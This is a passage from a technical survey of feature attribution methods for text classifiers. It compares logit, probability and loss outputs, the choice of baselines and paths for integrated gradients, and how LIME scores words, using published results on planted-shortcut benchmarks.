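| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.47 (41) | 0.29 (50) |

The logit's advantage is smaller for the token-in-context shortcut. In both sets of film reviews, explaining the logit gave higher precision but a slightly worse mean rank, so it was no better at finding both parts of the shortcut.

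Bastings and colleagues also tried other baselines. Excluding the zero baseline on BERT, the paper has 42 comparisons between logits and probabilities across both models. The logit had the higher precision in 35, the two tied in five, and the probability was ahead in two. Those two were the single token in SST2 on BERT with a padding-token baseline (0.81 for the probability and 0.79 for the logit) and the ordered pair in SST2 on the LSTM with an unknown-word baseline (0.77 and 0.71). Some of the gaps are only 0.01 and come from single runs, but the logit is clearly ahead overall.

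The number of steps also matters more for the probability than for the logit. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 raised the probability's precision for the token in context from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB. For the logit on BERT, the precision never changed by more than 0.02. The sigmoid's slope is above half its maximum only while the logit is between about −1.8 and 1.8, and the path may cross this range within a few steps.

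The probability did especially badly on Toxicity, where its precision for the single token was 0.28, compared with 0.70 for the logit. Toxic comments are rare in this dataset, so BERT may be confident that a comment made of mask tokens is harmless. Suppose the logit starts at −5 and ends at −9 for a harmless comment. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is about 54 times larger at the start than at the end, so the ranking depends mostly on gradients near the baseline, where every embedding is still close to that of the mask token. Bastings and colleagues do not report the outputs for their baselines, so this explanation is a guess.

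Other studies partly support this. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that on image classifiers, methods based on integration did better with logits, while the results of plain gradient methods fluctuated. Poerner and colleagues had more mixed results with integrated gradients. Switching from the logit to the probability raised the method's score from 0.87 to 0.96 for the CNN on Yelp but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.68 for the LSTM on subject-verb agreement. In their softmax models, the probability also depends on the other classes' logits, so these results don't isolate the effect of the slope.

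### Explaining the loss

Zaman and Belinkov compared two other outputs: the score of the top predicted class and the loss for the correct label. For correct class c, the loss is L = −log p_c, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_i} L = -\frac{1}{p_c}\,\nabla_{x_i}\,p_c$$

The factor 1/p_c is the same for every token. So if the top score is a probability and the model predicts the correct class, the loss gives the same gradient-norm ranking as the top score and reverses the top score's gradient-times-input ranking. If the top score is a logit, the rankings can differ, as they do for "article" and "voltage". Zaman and Belinkov do not state clearly whether their top score is a logit or a probability.

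| Method | Translations: top score | Translations: loss | Human highlights: top score | Human highlights: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.5664 | 0.5670 | 0.653 | 0.655 |
| Products, L2 norm | 0.7202 | 0.7208 | 0.651 | 0.653 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.6095 | 0.5636 | 0.633 | 0.599 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.1878 | 0.2439 | 0.473 | 0.465 |

The first two methods, which use only the gradient at the input, gave almost the same results for both outputs. If the top score is a probability, the small differences must come from texts that the model misclassified. In the translation test, the models misclassified between 15% and 19% of the English texts.

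Integrated gradients differed more because the factor 1/p_c changes along the path. Using the loss lowered the translation score with the L2 norm but raised it with the mean, so these results don't show that either output is better.

When signed scores explain the loss, words that raise the loss count against the correct label, so one has to reverse the scores before removing the "most important" words. Zaman and Belinkov's formula for the loss omits the minus sign, and they don't say whether they reversed the scores, which makes their masking results for signed methods hard to interpret. The translation test is unaffected, since reversing both rankings leaves their correlation unchanged.

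Explaining log p_c instead of the loss avoids the reversal. In a sigmoid model, the derivative of log p with respect to the logit is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small and falls towards 0 as p approaches 1. The log-probability therefore behaves like the logit at low probabilities but saturates at high ones. The scores for x₁ and x₂ in the two-token example are as follows.

| Logit at the baseline | Logit scores | Probability scores | Log-probability scores |
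|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 6 | 0.48 and 0.02 | 0.67 and 0.02 |
| −7 | 4 and 6 | 0.05 and 0.91 | 3.95 and 3.00 |

When the baseline logit is −7, x₁ ranks first for the log-probability, while x₂ ranks first for the other two outputs. Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities in preliminary tests on an image classifier and, with few exceptions, found no noticeable difference from ordinary probabilities.

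### Adding the same function to every logit

Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for integrated gradients, which contradicts the results of Bastings and colleagues. Their main argument is that a softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state the problem in general terms. Take any function h of the input and add it to every logit:

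$$\tilde f_c(x) = f_c(x) + h(x) \quad\text{for every class } c$$

Adding h(x) to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by e^{h(x)}, which cancels. The probabilities, the losses and their gradients therefore stay the same for every input. But each logit's gradient changes by ∇h, which can be anything. An h that varies steeply with the embedding of "the" could make "the" the top word in any explanation of a logit without changing any prediction.

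*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps for the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the predicted class, while heatmaps for the probabilities did not change.

This argument doesn't apply to the models of Bastings and colleagues, which have a single logit and a sigmoid. Each probability corresponds to exactly one logit, so the logit can't change without changing the predicted probability. Their experiments therefore show the harm caused by the probability saturating, but they can't show the benefit of comparing classes.

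It is also unclear how large the shared part of the logits is after ordinary training. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two final layers that make identical predictions on images. They explained the same logit for both with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network. On a grid of several images, 65.7% of the positive attribution fell on the correct image with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

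They also trained new final layers on networks while keeping the other weights fixed. They trained some with the usual softmax loss and others with binary cross-entropy, which gives each class its own sigmoid. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the binary cross-entropy loss but not the softmax loss. With one network, binary cross-entropy raised the share of attribution on the correct image from 52% to 92%. Integrated gradients also improved, but gradient-times-input did not improve consistently on conventional networks.

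Gairola and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because softmax allows all logits to shift by the same amount. But softmax training keeps the sum of the final layer's weight vectors at its starting value, or shrinks it if weight decay is used. Small random starting weights nearly cancel when averaged over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the part of the weights shared by all classes should be small in a normally trained layer. Binary cross-entropy may therefore help for another reason.

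Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients look informative if they can be arbitrary. They proposed that a logit partly reflects how typical an input is of its class, and that its gradient shows what would make the input more typical. To test this, they trained image classifiers whose logits matched the distribution of the data to different degrees. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured accuracy, which should stay high if those pixels are unimportant. Accuracy stayed higher when the match was closer. Gradients from the better-matched models even identified the pixels unimportant to a standard model better than that model's own gradients did.

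They advise against using logit gradients to interpret models. But they also warn that the loss gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, so small amounts of training noise can dominate it. This problem is different from the effect of the common factor p(1 − p), which shrinks all the gradients but keeps their order.

### Comparing one class with the others

One can also explain the difference between two logits, f_c − f_k. This equals log(p_c/p_k), so it doesn't change when the same function is added to both logits, and it doesn't level off as the model becomes confident. In the earlier example, explaining the electronics logit minus the medicine logit gives "voltage" a score of 2, "article" 0 and "patient" −3.

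*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows why such comparisons are useful. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, layer-wise relevance propagation produced almost the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. When the researchers contrasted the two classes, the map for "zebra" highlighted only the zebra.

With more than two classes, one has to decide what to compare against. Wang and Wang describe two existing options, the average of the other logits and the highest of them. They propose a weighted average instead, in which each other class k has the weight p_k/(1 − p_c), its share of the remaining probability. The gradient of this contrast gives the same ranking as the gradient of the probability, because the softmax formula can also be written as

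$$\nabla_{x_i}\,p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla_{x_i} f_c - \sum_{k\neq c}\frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\,\nabla_{x_i} f_k\Big)$$

In one of their examples, an image classifier gave a picture of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.221 for that species and 0.731 for northern fulmar. They blurred the pixels that Grad-CAM, a method that makes heatmaps from a network's internal activations, marked as counting against "albatross", which should have raised the albatross's probability. The probability fell below 0.05 when they used the heatmap for the albatross logit, but rose to 0.835 when they used the one for the weighted contrast.

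*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) points out a weakness in this evidence. All the results measure success by the class probability, so it seems obvious that a method explaining the probability will beat one explaining the logit.

The part of the formula in brackets is itself the gradient of an output, the log-odds of class c against all other classes:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = f_c - \log\sum_{k\neq c}e^{f_k}$$

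At a single input, the probability, log-probability and log-odds therefore all give the same ranking by gradient norm or gradient-times-input. With integrated gradients, the rankings can differ, and the log-odds have the advantage of comparing the classes without the sigmoid's saturation. In a model with a single logit, the log-odds of class 1 are that logit, the output that usually did better in the tests by Bastings and colleagues. A useful next test would be whether explaining the log-odds identifies planted shortcuts equally well in text classifiers with several classes.

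## The baseline in integrated gradients

After choosing an output to explain, a user of integrated gradients must choose a baseline to compare it with. In the BERT experiments of Bastings and colleagues, changing only the baseline raised the precision for the ordered pair in SST2 from 0.14 to 0.71.

### Completeness

Completeness, the property that all the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), follows from the chain rule. Write z(α) = b + α(x − b) for the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input. As α grows, the output changes at the rate

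$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(z(\alpha)) = \sum_i \nabla_{x_i} f(z(\alpha)) \cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(b). Each term on the right belongs to one token, and the sum of a token's terms along the path is its integrated-gradients score. The scores of all the tokens therefore add up to f(x) − f(b), which depends on the user's choice of baseline b as well as on the input x.

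A linear model is enough to see the effect. For f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (3, 1), the output is 9.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

With the zero baseline, x₁ ranks first. With the baseline (2, 0), x₂ does. The model is linear, with gradients of 2 and 3 everywhere, so the reversal comes entirely from the change of baseline. Both rankings are correct. The first explains the change in output from 0 to 9, and the second explains the change from 4 to 9. If x₁ is usually about 2, the second is probably more useful.

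In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested salience methods on a network that forecasts a small chaotic weather model. Because they knew the model's equations, they could calculate reference scores from the physics. They needed separate references for gradient-times-input, where the method fixes the baseline, and for integrated gradients, where the user picks it. They concluded that each family of methods measures something different, and that none of them approximates a single true explanation.

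Completeness is a weak guarantee, because a rule that gave the whole difference to the first word of every text would also satisfy it. Completeness is more useful for catching mistakes, including those in code. A notebook by Christopher Potts has a short version of integrated gradients that computes the points on the path as (b + k/m)(x − b). The formula should be b + (k/m)(x − b), which gives the same points for a zero baseline but generally not for others. With b = 1 and x = 3, the notebook's path runs from 2 to 4 instead of from 1 to 3. For the function x², the score would be 12, while the true difference is 9 − 1 = 8.

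### When one vector replaces every word

In the linear example, the two baselines differ in x₁ but not in x₂. For text, people usually put the same vector in place of every word, which limits what the baseline can do. Take a model that multiplies each embedding by the same weight vector w and adds up the results. A token's score is then

$$s_i = w\cdot x_i - w\cdot b$$

A different baseline shifts every score by the same amount, so the order stays the same. Suppose "superb", "the" and "dull" score 3, 0.5 and −2 with a zero baseline. With a baseline b for which w · b = 1, they score 2, −0.5 and −3. "The" now counts against the positive label, and a display would colour it differently, but it still ranks second.

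Changing the baseline can change how a text's words rank only if the model is nonlinear or treats positions differently. Both are true of BERT, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

### Candidates for an absent word

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Researchers have used or proposed several stand-ins:

- The *zero vector* is the typical choice according to the documentation of PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool* (LIT), the Google software that produced the four conflicting results for "eastwood". It is not the embedding of any token.
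- The *padding token* fills up short texts so that a batch has one length. Implementations of BERT normally tell the network to ignore padded positions, so the model has little practice in reading this token as part of a text.
- The *unknown-word token* replaces words that are missing from the vocabulary. The LSTM of Bastings and colleagues saw it often, because they also replaced a tenth of the words with it at random during training.
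- The *[MASK] token* comes closest to meaning "a word is missing here". BERT learned it in its general training by guessing hidden words, but did not see it while training on the classification task.
- The *average embedding* is the mean over many words. It lies in the middle of the embeddings but represents no word, and it is usually shorter than they are because their differences cancel.

Sarpong and Commey also list baselines that keep some of the input's structure, such as a paraphrase of a sentence. A paraphrase would be a good baseline for finding out why the model reacts to one wording and not to another, but a poor one for finding out what the model relies on in both.

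Integrated gradients scores each token with a dot product with x_i − b_i, so a token whose embedding equals its baseline always scores zero. With an unknown-word baseline, every unknown word scores zero, even if unknown words make the model more likely to classify a comment as toxic. Bastings and colleagues left the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a text unchanged in their non-zero baselines, so these markers score zero too.

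The model's prediction for the baseline also matters. Suppose a comment consisting only of [MASK] tokens has a logit of −5, which means "harmless", and the comment under study has a logit of −5.2. The scores then add up to the difference, −0.2. The user wanted to know why the model considers the comment harmless, but the scores explain why the model considers it slightly more harmless than the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, recommends checking that the output for the baseline is close to zero. For a model with a single logit, this means that the model is undecided about the baseline.

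*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021) states that the quality of the scores depends on the baseline and that the user needs to choose it carefully. Text classifiers come with little guidance on how to choose one.

### Baselines and planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues tried three baselines on each model. The table gives the precision on BERT for explanations of the logit, with the mean rank in brackets. The [MASK] results are for 1,000 steps.

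| Test, BERT | Zero vector | [MASK] | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.29 (16) | 0.71 (2) | 0.79 (4) |
| SST2, token in context | 0.58 (17) | 0.58 (14) | 0.27 (18) |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.31 (24) | 0.71 (5) | 0.14 (14) |
| IMDB, single token | 0.59 (105) | 0.99 (1) | 0.28 (120) |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.35 (213) | 0.64 (109) | 0.47 (243) |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.50 (190) | 0.61 (83) | 0.27 (141) |
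| Toxicity, single token | 0.41 (33) | 0.70 (4) | 0.36 (3) |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.43 (88) | 0.50 (65) | 0.46 (92) |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.47 (69) | 0.47 (41) | 0.18 (31) |

[MASK] is the best of the three baselines. It had the highest precision in six tests and tied with the zero vector in two. Padding had higher precision only on the single token in SST2. [MASK] also had a better mean rank than the zero vector in all nine tests. But it matched the gradient norm only on the single token in IMDB, where both had a precision of 0.99, and fell well short of it in the other tests.

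Padding gave erratic results. It had the highest precision of any baseline on one SST2 shortcut and the lowest on another. Its precision of 0.14 for the ordered pair is barely above the 0.10 for random scores on the LSTM's version of the same texts. If BERT has always ignored padded positions, training has probably not made the padding embedding meaningful, so the path may start from a nearly arbitrary point. Bastings and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

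However, precision alone understates how well padding performs. For the single token in Toxicity, padding had slightly lower precision than the zero vector (0.36 against 0.41), but its mean rank was 3 instead of 33. A developer would usually find the token among the first few with padding, while the zero vector often placed it far down the list. For the ordered pairs, padding also had lower precision but a better mean rank in all three datasets.

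Some of [MASK]'s failures might also occur because the model already favours one label at the baseline. If a review made of [MASK] tokens has a strongly negative logit, its logit differs little from that of a negative review. Integrated gradients then has little difference to divide among the tokens, and #0 may get a low score even though it determines the label. Computing the precision separately for the two labels would help check this, but the paper does not report these figures.

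On the LSTM, integrated gradients found the token in the single-token shortcut at least 99% of the time in every dataset, with each of the three baselines. The choice of baseline mattered for the two-token shortcuts, so testing only the single-token shortcut would have missed its effect.

| Test, LSTM | Zero vector | Unknown word | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, token in context | 0.72 (11) | 0.88 (6) | 0.77 (10) |
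| SST2, ordered pair | 0.83 (6) | 0.71 (12) | 0.85 (6) |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.67 (118) | 0.71 (113) | 0.67 (126) |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.79 (95) | 0.81 (89) | 0.79 (100) |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.95 (3) | 0.71 (30) | 0.68 (26) |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.95 (3) | 0.78 (20) | 0.67 (20) |

No baseline was best in every test. The unknown word was best for the token in context in SST2 and worst for the ordered pair in the same dataset. The zero vector was clearly best on Toxicity, where it found nearly all the planted tokens within the first three places. So the result for BERT doesn't show that a real token is generally a better baseline than the zero vector. Nor do the results for the two models show which real token is best, because Bastings and colleagues did not try the unknown word as a baseline for integrated gradients on BERT.

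### The number of steps

According to PAIR's documentation, finding the right number of steps takes effort. In these experiments the number hardly mattered, apart from the gain for the token in context when explaining BERT's probability from the [MASK] baseline. On the LSTM, increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 changed precision by at most 0.02 for the logit. For the probability, the largest change was a drop from 0.78 to 0.75.

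Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 took ten times as much computation for little benefit. The choice of baseline affected the ranking much more. But a stable ranking doesn't prove that the scores have converged, and BERT's scores may never converge with a zero baseline.

### Why the zero baseline matched gradient-times-input on BERT

On BERT, gradient-times-input matched integrated gradients from a zero baseline with both 100 and 1,000 steps, and for both the logit and the probability. The mean ranks also agreed, except in four tests, where they differed by one. Bastings and colleagues conclude that one step from the zero baseline is as good as a thousand, but they do not explain why.

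Layer normalisation, which removes the scale of a token's vector, suggests a candidate explanation. Suppose that multiplying all the embeddings of a text by a positive number c leaves the output unchanged. Because short embeddings have large gradients, shrinking the text to half its size then doubles the gradient. In general,

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(c\,x) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

With a zero baseline, the k-th point on the path is the text shrunk to k/m of its size, so the gradient there is m/k times the ordinary gradient g_i. The integrated-gradients score becomes

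$$s_i = \left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k}\,g_i\right]\cdot x_i = \left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m\right) g_i\cdot x_i$$

The sum in round brackets is the m-th *harmonic number*. It is about 5.19 for 100 steps and 7.49 for 1,000, and it is the same for every token. Integrated gradients therefore multiplies every gradient-times-input score by the same positive number, which can't change the ranking. Switching from the logit to the probability can't change the ranking either, because the output is the same at every point on the path, and so is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope only multiplies every score by another common factor.

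The scores would then keep growing with the number of steps, because the harmonic numbers have no upper limit. Each tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3 to the factor. Anyone who compared only the rankings would conclude that 100 steps are enough, even though the sum of the scores would have no fixed relation to f(x) − f(0).

The missing part of the path is very close to zero. Scale matters only there, because the constant ε in layer normalisation is no longer negligible. BERT's published code sets ε to 10⁻¹². If the embedding values have a standard deviation of about 0.05, they must be scaled down to roughly a fifty-thousandth of their size before ε matters. With 1,000 steps, the first is at one thousandth, so no step falls in this region.

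The LSTM results support the explanation, because the LSTM does not normalise its embeddings and the two methods gave different results. For the token in context, gradient-times-input had a precision of 0.35 on IMDB and 0.68 on Toxicity, compared with 0.67 and 0.95 for integrated gradients from zero. The two methods also differ on a single-input model in Potts's notebook, where gradient-times-input gives 0 and integrated gradients from zero gives 1, so they do not match in general.

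### Which embeddings shrink?

The explanation is incomplete because it works only if the program shrinks the whole sum of the word, position and segment embeddings, then multiplies the gradient by the word embedding alone. BERT normalises this sum, so the scale disappears only if all three embeddings shrink together. But multiplying the gradient by the whole sum would give every token a score of zero.

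If the word embeddings shrink but the position embeddings don't, the match should no longer hold. The simplified model from the discussion of layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its length and outputs the first value of the result, shows the difference.

| Calculation | Word (1, 4), position (2, 0) | Word (3, 1), position (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | −0.256 | 0.288 |
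| Whole sum shrinks, 100 steps | −1.33 | 1.49 |
| Whole sum shrinks, 1,000 steps | −1.92 | 2.16 |
| Only the word shrinks, many steps | −0.40 | 0.60 |

Shrinking the whole sum multiplies both gradient-times-input scores by the same factor, but shrinking only the word multiplies one by 1.56 and the other by 2.08. Because these factors differ between tokens, the ranking could change in a longer text.

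Bastings and colleagues write that they multiply the gradient by the "input word embedding", which fits half of the requirement. PAIR's documentation describes the path as running between a token's "embedding vectors" and the baseline, which fits either way of shrinking. The harmonic-number explanation therefore remains only a possibility until someone checks which vectors the experiment's code scaled. Anyone can also test it without seeing the original code, by running both versions of the path on the models that Bastings and colleagues have released. The version that shrinks the whole sum should raise every score by 44% between 100 and 1,000 steps and reproduce the published precision.

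A later experiment shows that the match depends on the implementation or the model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on text using DiffID, the Insertion score minus the Deletion score, so higher is better. The paper's usual baseline is zero.

| Model and data | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients |
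|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 0.238 | 0.272 |
| BERT, SST2 | 0.238 | 0.268 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.215 | 0.228 |
| Larger BERT, IMDB | 0.195 | 0.162 |

The methods produced different rankings here, which would be expected if Kim and colleagues shrank only the word embeddings. The first point on the path could also explain the difference. The formula of Bastings and colleagues starts one step away from the baseline, whereas the code that Kim and colleagues published for images also evaluates the gradient at the baseline. At a vector of zeros, the slope of layer normalisation is about 1/√ε, or a million, so this one point could outweigh all the others.

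### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is right, one can use many. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, trace this idea to a 2020 article by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who argued that each baseline expresses a different notion of what it means for information to be missing. *Expected gradients*, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, draws baselines at random from a reference set, typically the training data, and averages the scores:

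$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\,s_i(x;b)\,\big], \qquad \sum_i s_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[f(b)\big]$$

The scores now explain how the output differs from the model's average output. A film review, for example, is compared with other film reviews instead of an unnatural string of [MASK] tokens.

Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the set. In the linear example, weighting (0, 0) and (2, 0) equally gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 3, so x₁ ranks first. If four out of five baselines are (2, 0), x₁ scores 2.8 and x₂ still scores 3, so x₂ ranks first. Martino and Tschiatschek also describe later proposals that weight baselines by suitability or choose them from a relevant group. In a particle-physics study, for example, averaging over background events gave more meaningful results than a zero baseline.

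Expected gradients is harder to use on text because it subtracts one text from another position by position. It pairs the fifth word of one review with the fifth word of another, even if the two are unrelated. Reviews also differ in length, so some words have no counterpart without padding. Although both ends of the path are real reviews, the points between them are blends of unrelated words. Bastings and colleagues did not test expected gradients, so there is no comparable figure for how well it finds planted shortcuts.

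### Changing the path

Another approach keeps the baseline but takes a different route from it to the input. Any smooth route preserves completeness, since the changes along it still add up to f(x) − f(b), but it can divide that total differently among the input features. Kim and colleagues measured how strongly the baseline affects ordinary integrated gradients on images, and whether another route reduces the effect. They used ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet pictures, and scored the results with DiffID.

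| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, straight path | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With the straight path, replacing the zero image with a blurred copy of the input nearly doubled the score. *Guided integrated gradients* changes the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where the gradient is noisy. *Spectral integrated gradients*, the method that Kim and colleagues introduce, breaks the difference between baseline and image into patterns and adds the largest ones first, so broad shapes appear early on the path and fine details late. The scores of spectral integrated gradients varied by only 0.03 between baselines. The replacement pixels in DiffID may favour some baselines over others, but the zero image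 was still a poor choice for the straight path.

The same idea failed for text. Kim and colleagues treated a text's embeddings as a table of numbers, with one row per token, and added the table's largest patterns first. A setting controls how strictly the path follows this order. On SST2 with BERT, a strict order gave a DiffID of 0.225. An order so loose that the path was almost straight gave 0.269, practically the same score as ordinary integrated gradients. The strict order was also worse in two of the other three text experiments. Kim and colleagues conclude that the largest patterns in the embeddings don't generally correspond to anything like the outline of a picture, and they recommend the method mainly for images.

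### A baseline defined by the prediction

Martino and Tschiatschek drop the input baseline altogether. For them, "no information" means that the model has no preference, so each of the C classes has probability 1/C. FRInGe starts at the input and works towards that prediction:

1. It takes the square roots of the predicted probabilities, which form a point on a sphere of radius one, and draws the shortest arc from there to the point for equal probabilities.
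2. It marks waypoints along this arc. With two classes and a starting probability of 0.95, the halfway point is about 0.77.
3. It changes the input in small steps so that the model's predictions follow the waypoints. Limits on each step keep both the input and the prediction from jumping, and extra terms favour smooth changes to the image.
4. It adds up the gradients of the logit along the resulting route, as integrated gradients does.

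The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at the endpoint the method reaches, which may not be exactly undecided. In tests against ten existing methods on six image classifiers, FRInGe had the highest average Magnitude Aligned Scoring for insertion on five. This measure is higher when the sizes of the scores match the gain in confidence as parts of the image are restored. On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients. A method that follows a path of gradual deblurring did better on plain Insertion and Deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that these tests also blur the image, which may have helped that method.

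For a sentiment classifier with a single logit, an undecided prediction means a logit of zero, so the scores would add up to the logit itself. This is attractive, and it avoids the problem of a blank text that already counts as harmless. But many different inputs produce an equal-probability prediction, and which one becomes the baseline depends on FRInGe's steps. Martino and Tschiatschek tested only images and note that other kinds of data need their own smoothing terms and validation. Unlike neighbouring pixels, neighbouring words don't tend to be similar, so it's unclear what smoothness should mean for a text.

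### The gradient norm's implicit baseline

A route that starts at the input also gives a new way to understand the gradient norm. Let f be the logit of the predicted class, and take one small step of size η in the direction that lowers it fastest. The new point is x′ = x − ηg. Using x′ as the baseline, and assuming that the gradient barely changes over such a short distance, the scores are

$$s_i \approx g_i\cdot(x_i - x'_i) = \eta\, g_i\cdot g_i = \eta\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2$$

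If the baseline x′ is a very small step from the input x against the gradient, each token's integrated gradients score is the squared L2 norm of its gradient times a constant, so the scores rank tokens in the same order as the L2 norm. These scores add up to the drop in the logit from x to x′. The gradient norm can therefore be seen as integrated gradients with a baseline very close to the input, whereas gradient-times-input has a baseline of zero.

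With this baseline, no token can have a negative score. The position and segment embeddings don't affect the comparison either, since they are the same at both ends. This removes the two suspected causes of gradient-times-input's wrong signs on BERT. However, x′ is a slightly distorted copy of the original text, not a text with information missing. The score for "eastwood" therefore reflects how much of the distortion falls on that token, not what the model would predict without the name.

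### Models that learn what absence means

The other remedies leave the model unchanged, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) change how it is trained in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Like Hase and colleagues, they object that an ordinary model was never trained on the zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks used to represent missing words.

Their model, Steerling-8B, is a *diffusion language model* with eight billion parameters. In training, it sees texts in which each token has been replaced by [MASK] with some probability, and it has to restore the originals. The probability varies from 0 to 1, so the model practises on texts with a few gaps, with many, and with nothing but gaps. Masking a token then creates a kind of input that the model knows. To score token i, Madsen and colleagues compare the logit of an output token y with and without it:

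$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here x with the subscript \i is the text with [MASK] in place of token i. The score comes from two runs of the model, so it requires no gradient or path.

Such training would only partly help integrated gradients. A baseline of [MASK] tokens would resemble Steerling-8B's training inputs, whereas a BERT classifier is trained on [MASK] only before fine-tuning. But halfway along the path, every embedding is a mixture of a word and [MASK], and neither model was trained on such mixtures. The single-token score avoids the mixtures but gives up completeness, because redundant words, such as "superb" and "wonderful" in one review, can both score near zero.

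Training also takes a lot of data. Steerling-8B learned from 1.2 trillion tokens of text, then another 150 billion. Its average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the approach doesn't seem to severely weaken a model. For a BERT classifier, the closest equivalent is the training on partly masked texts that Hase and colleagues tried.

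## LIME: replacement tokens, samples and the fitted model

LIME also needs something to stand for an absent word, but it changes the text itself and then records the model's output. It uses no gradients, so it works on any model one can query. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016.

In the nine tests with planted shortcuts by Bastings and colleagues, LIME was the only one of the four methods that did well on both BERT and the LSTM. Its best configuration had an average precision of 0.83 on BERT and 0.85 on the LSTM, while the gradient's L2 norm averaged 0.98 on BERT and 0.61 on the LSTM. With poor settings, LIME's average on BERT fell to 0.63.

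### From masks to weights

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the procedure of the original software package. For a text with d distinct words, it works as follows:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d at random, pick s of the words at random, and remove every occurrence of them.
2. Repeat this n times. Each altered copy has a mask z, a list with a 1 for every word that is still there and a 0 for every word that is gone.
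3. Run the model on each copy and record the output y.
4. Give each copy a sample weight π, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts y from z, with a small penalty λ on large coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\big(y_i-\beta_0-\beta_1 z_{i1}-\dots-\beta_d z_{id}\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

6. Use the coefficient β_j as the score of word j.

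A two-word text has only four possible copies. The table gives invented outputs for two ways of removing a word, and the resulting scores when all four copies count equally and there is no penalty.

| | Replacement token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output with the first word only | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Output with the second word only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Output with neither word | 0.1 | 0.1 |
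| Score of the first word | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Score of the second word | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each word's score is the model's average output on the copies that contain the word minus its average output on the copies that don't. With the replacement token, the first word scores (0.9 + 0.7)/2 − (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6. Deleting words instead of replacing them reverses the ranking, although the model and the original text are the same.

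For longer texts, Mardaoui and Garreau derive the exact scores that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. Subtracting their formula for word k from the one for word j leaves

$$\beta_j-\beta_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j y]-\mathbb{E}[\pi z_k y]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j]-\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j z_k]}$$

The denominator is always positive, and copies that contain both words cancel in the numerator. LIME therefore ranks word j above word k if the copies with j but not k have a higher weighted average output than the copies with k but not j. In the example, these averages are 0.7 and 0.3 with the replacement token, and 0.3 and 0.7 with deletion. The outputs for "both" and "neither" don't affect the order.

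### Rules that need several words

Mardaoui and Garreau also calculate what LIME returns for models simple enough that the right answer is known. If a model's output depends only on whether one word is present, that word scores 1 and all others score 0. If the output depends on whether p words are all present, those words share the top score and the rest score close to zero.

The shared score falls quickly as p grows. If all copies have the same sample weight, their formulas put each required word above the other words by

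$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

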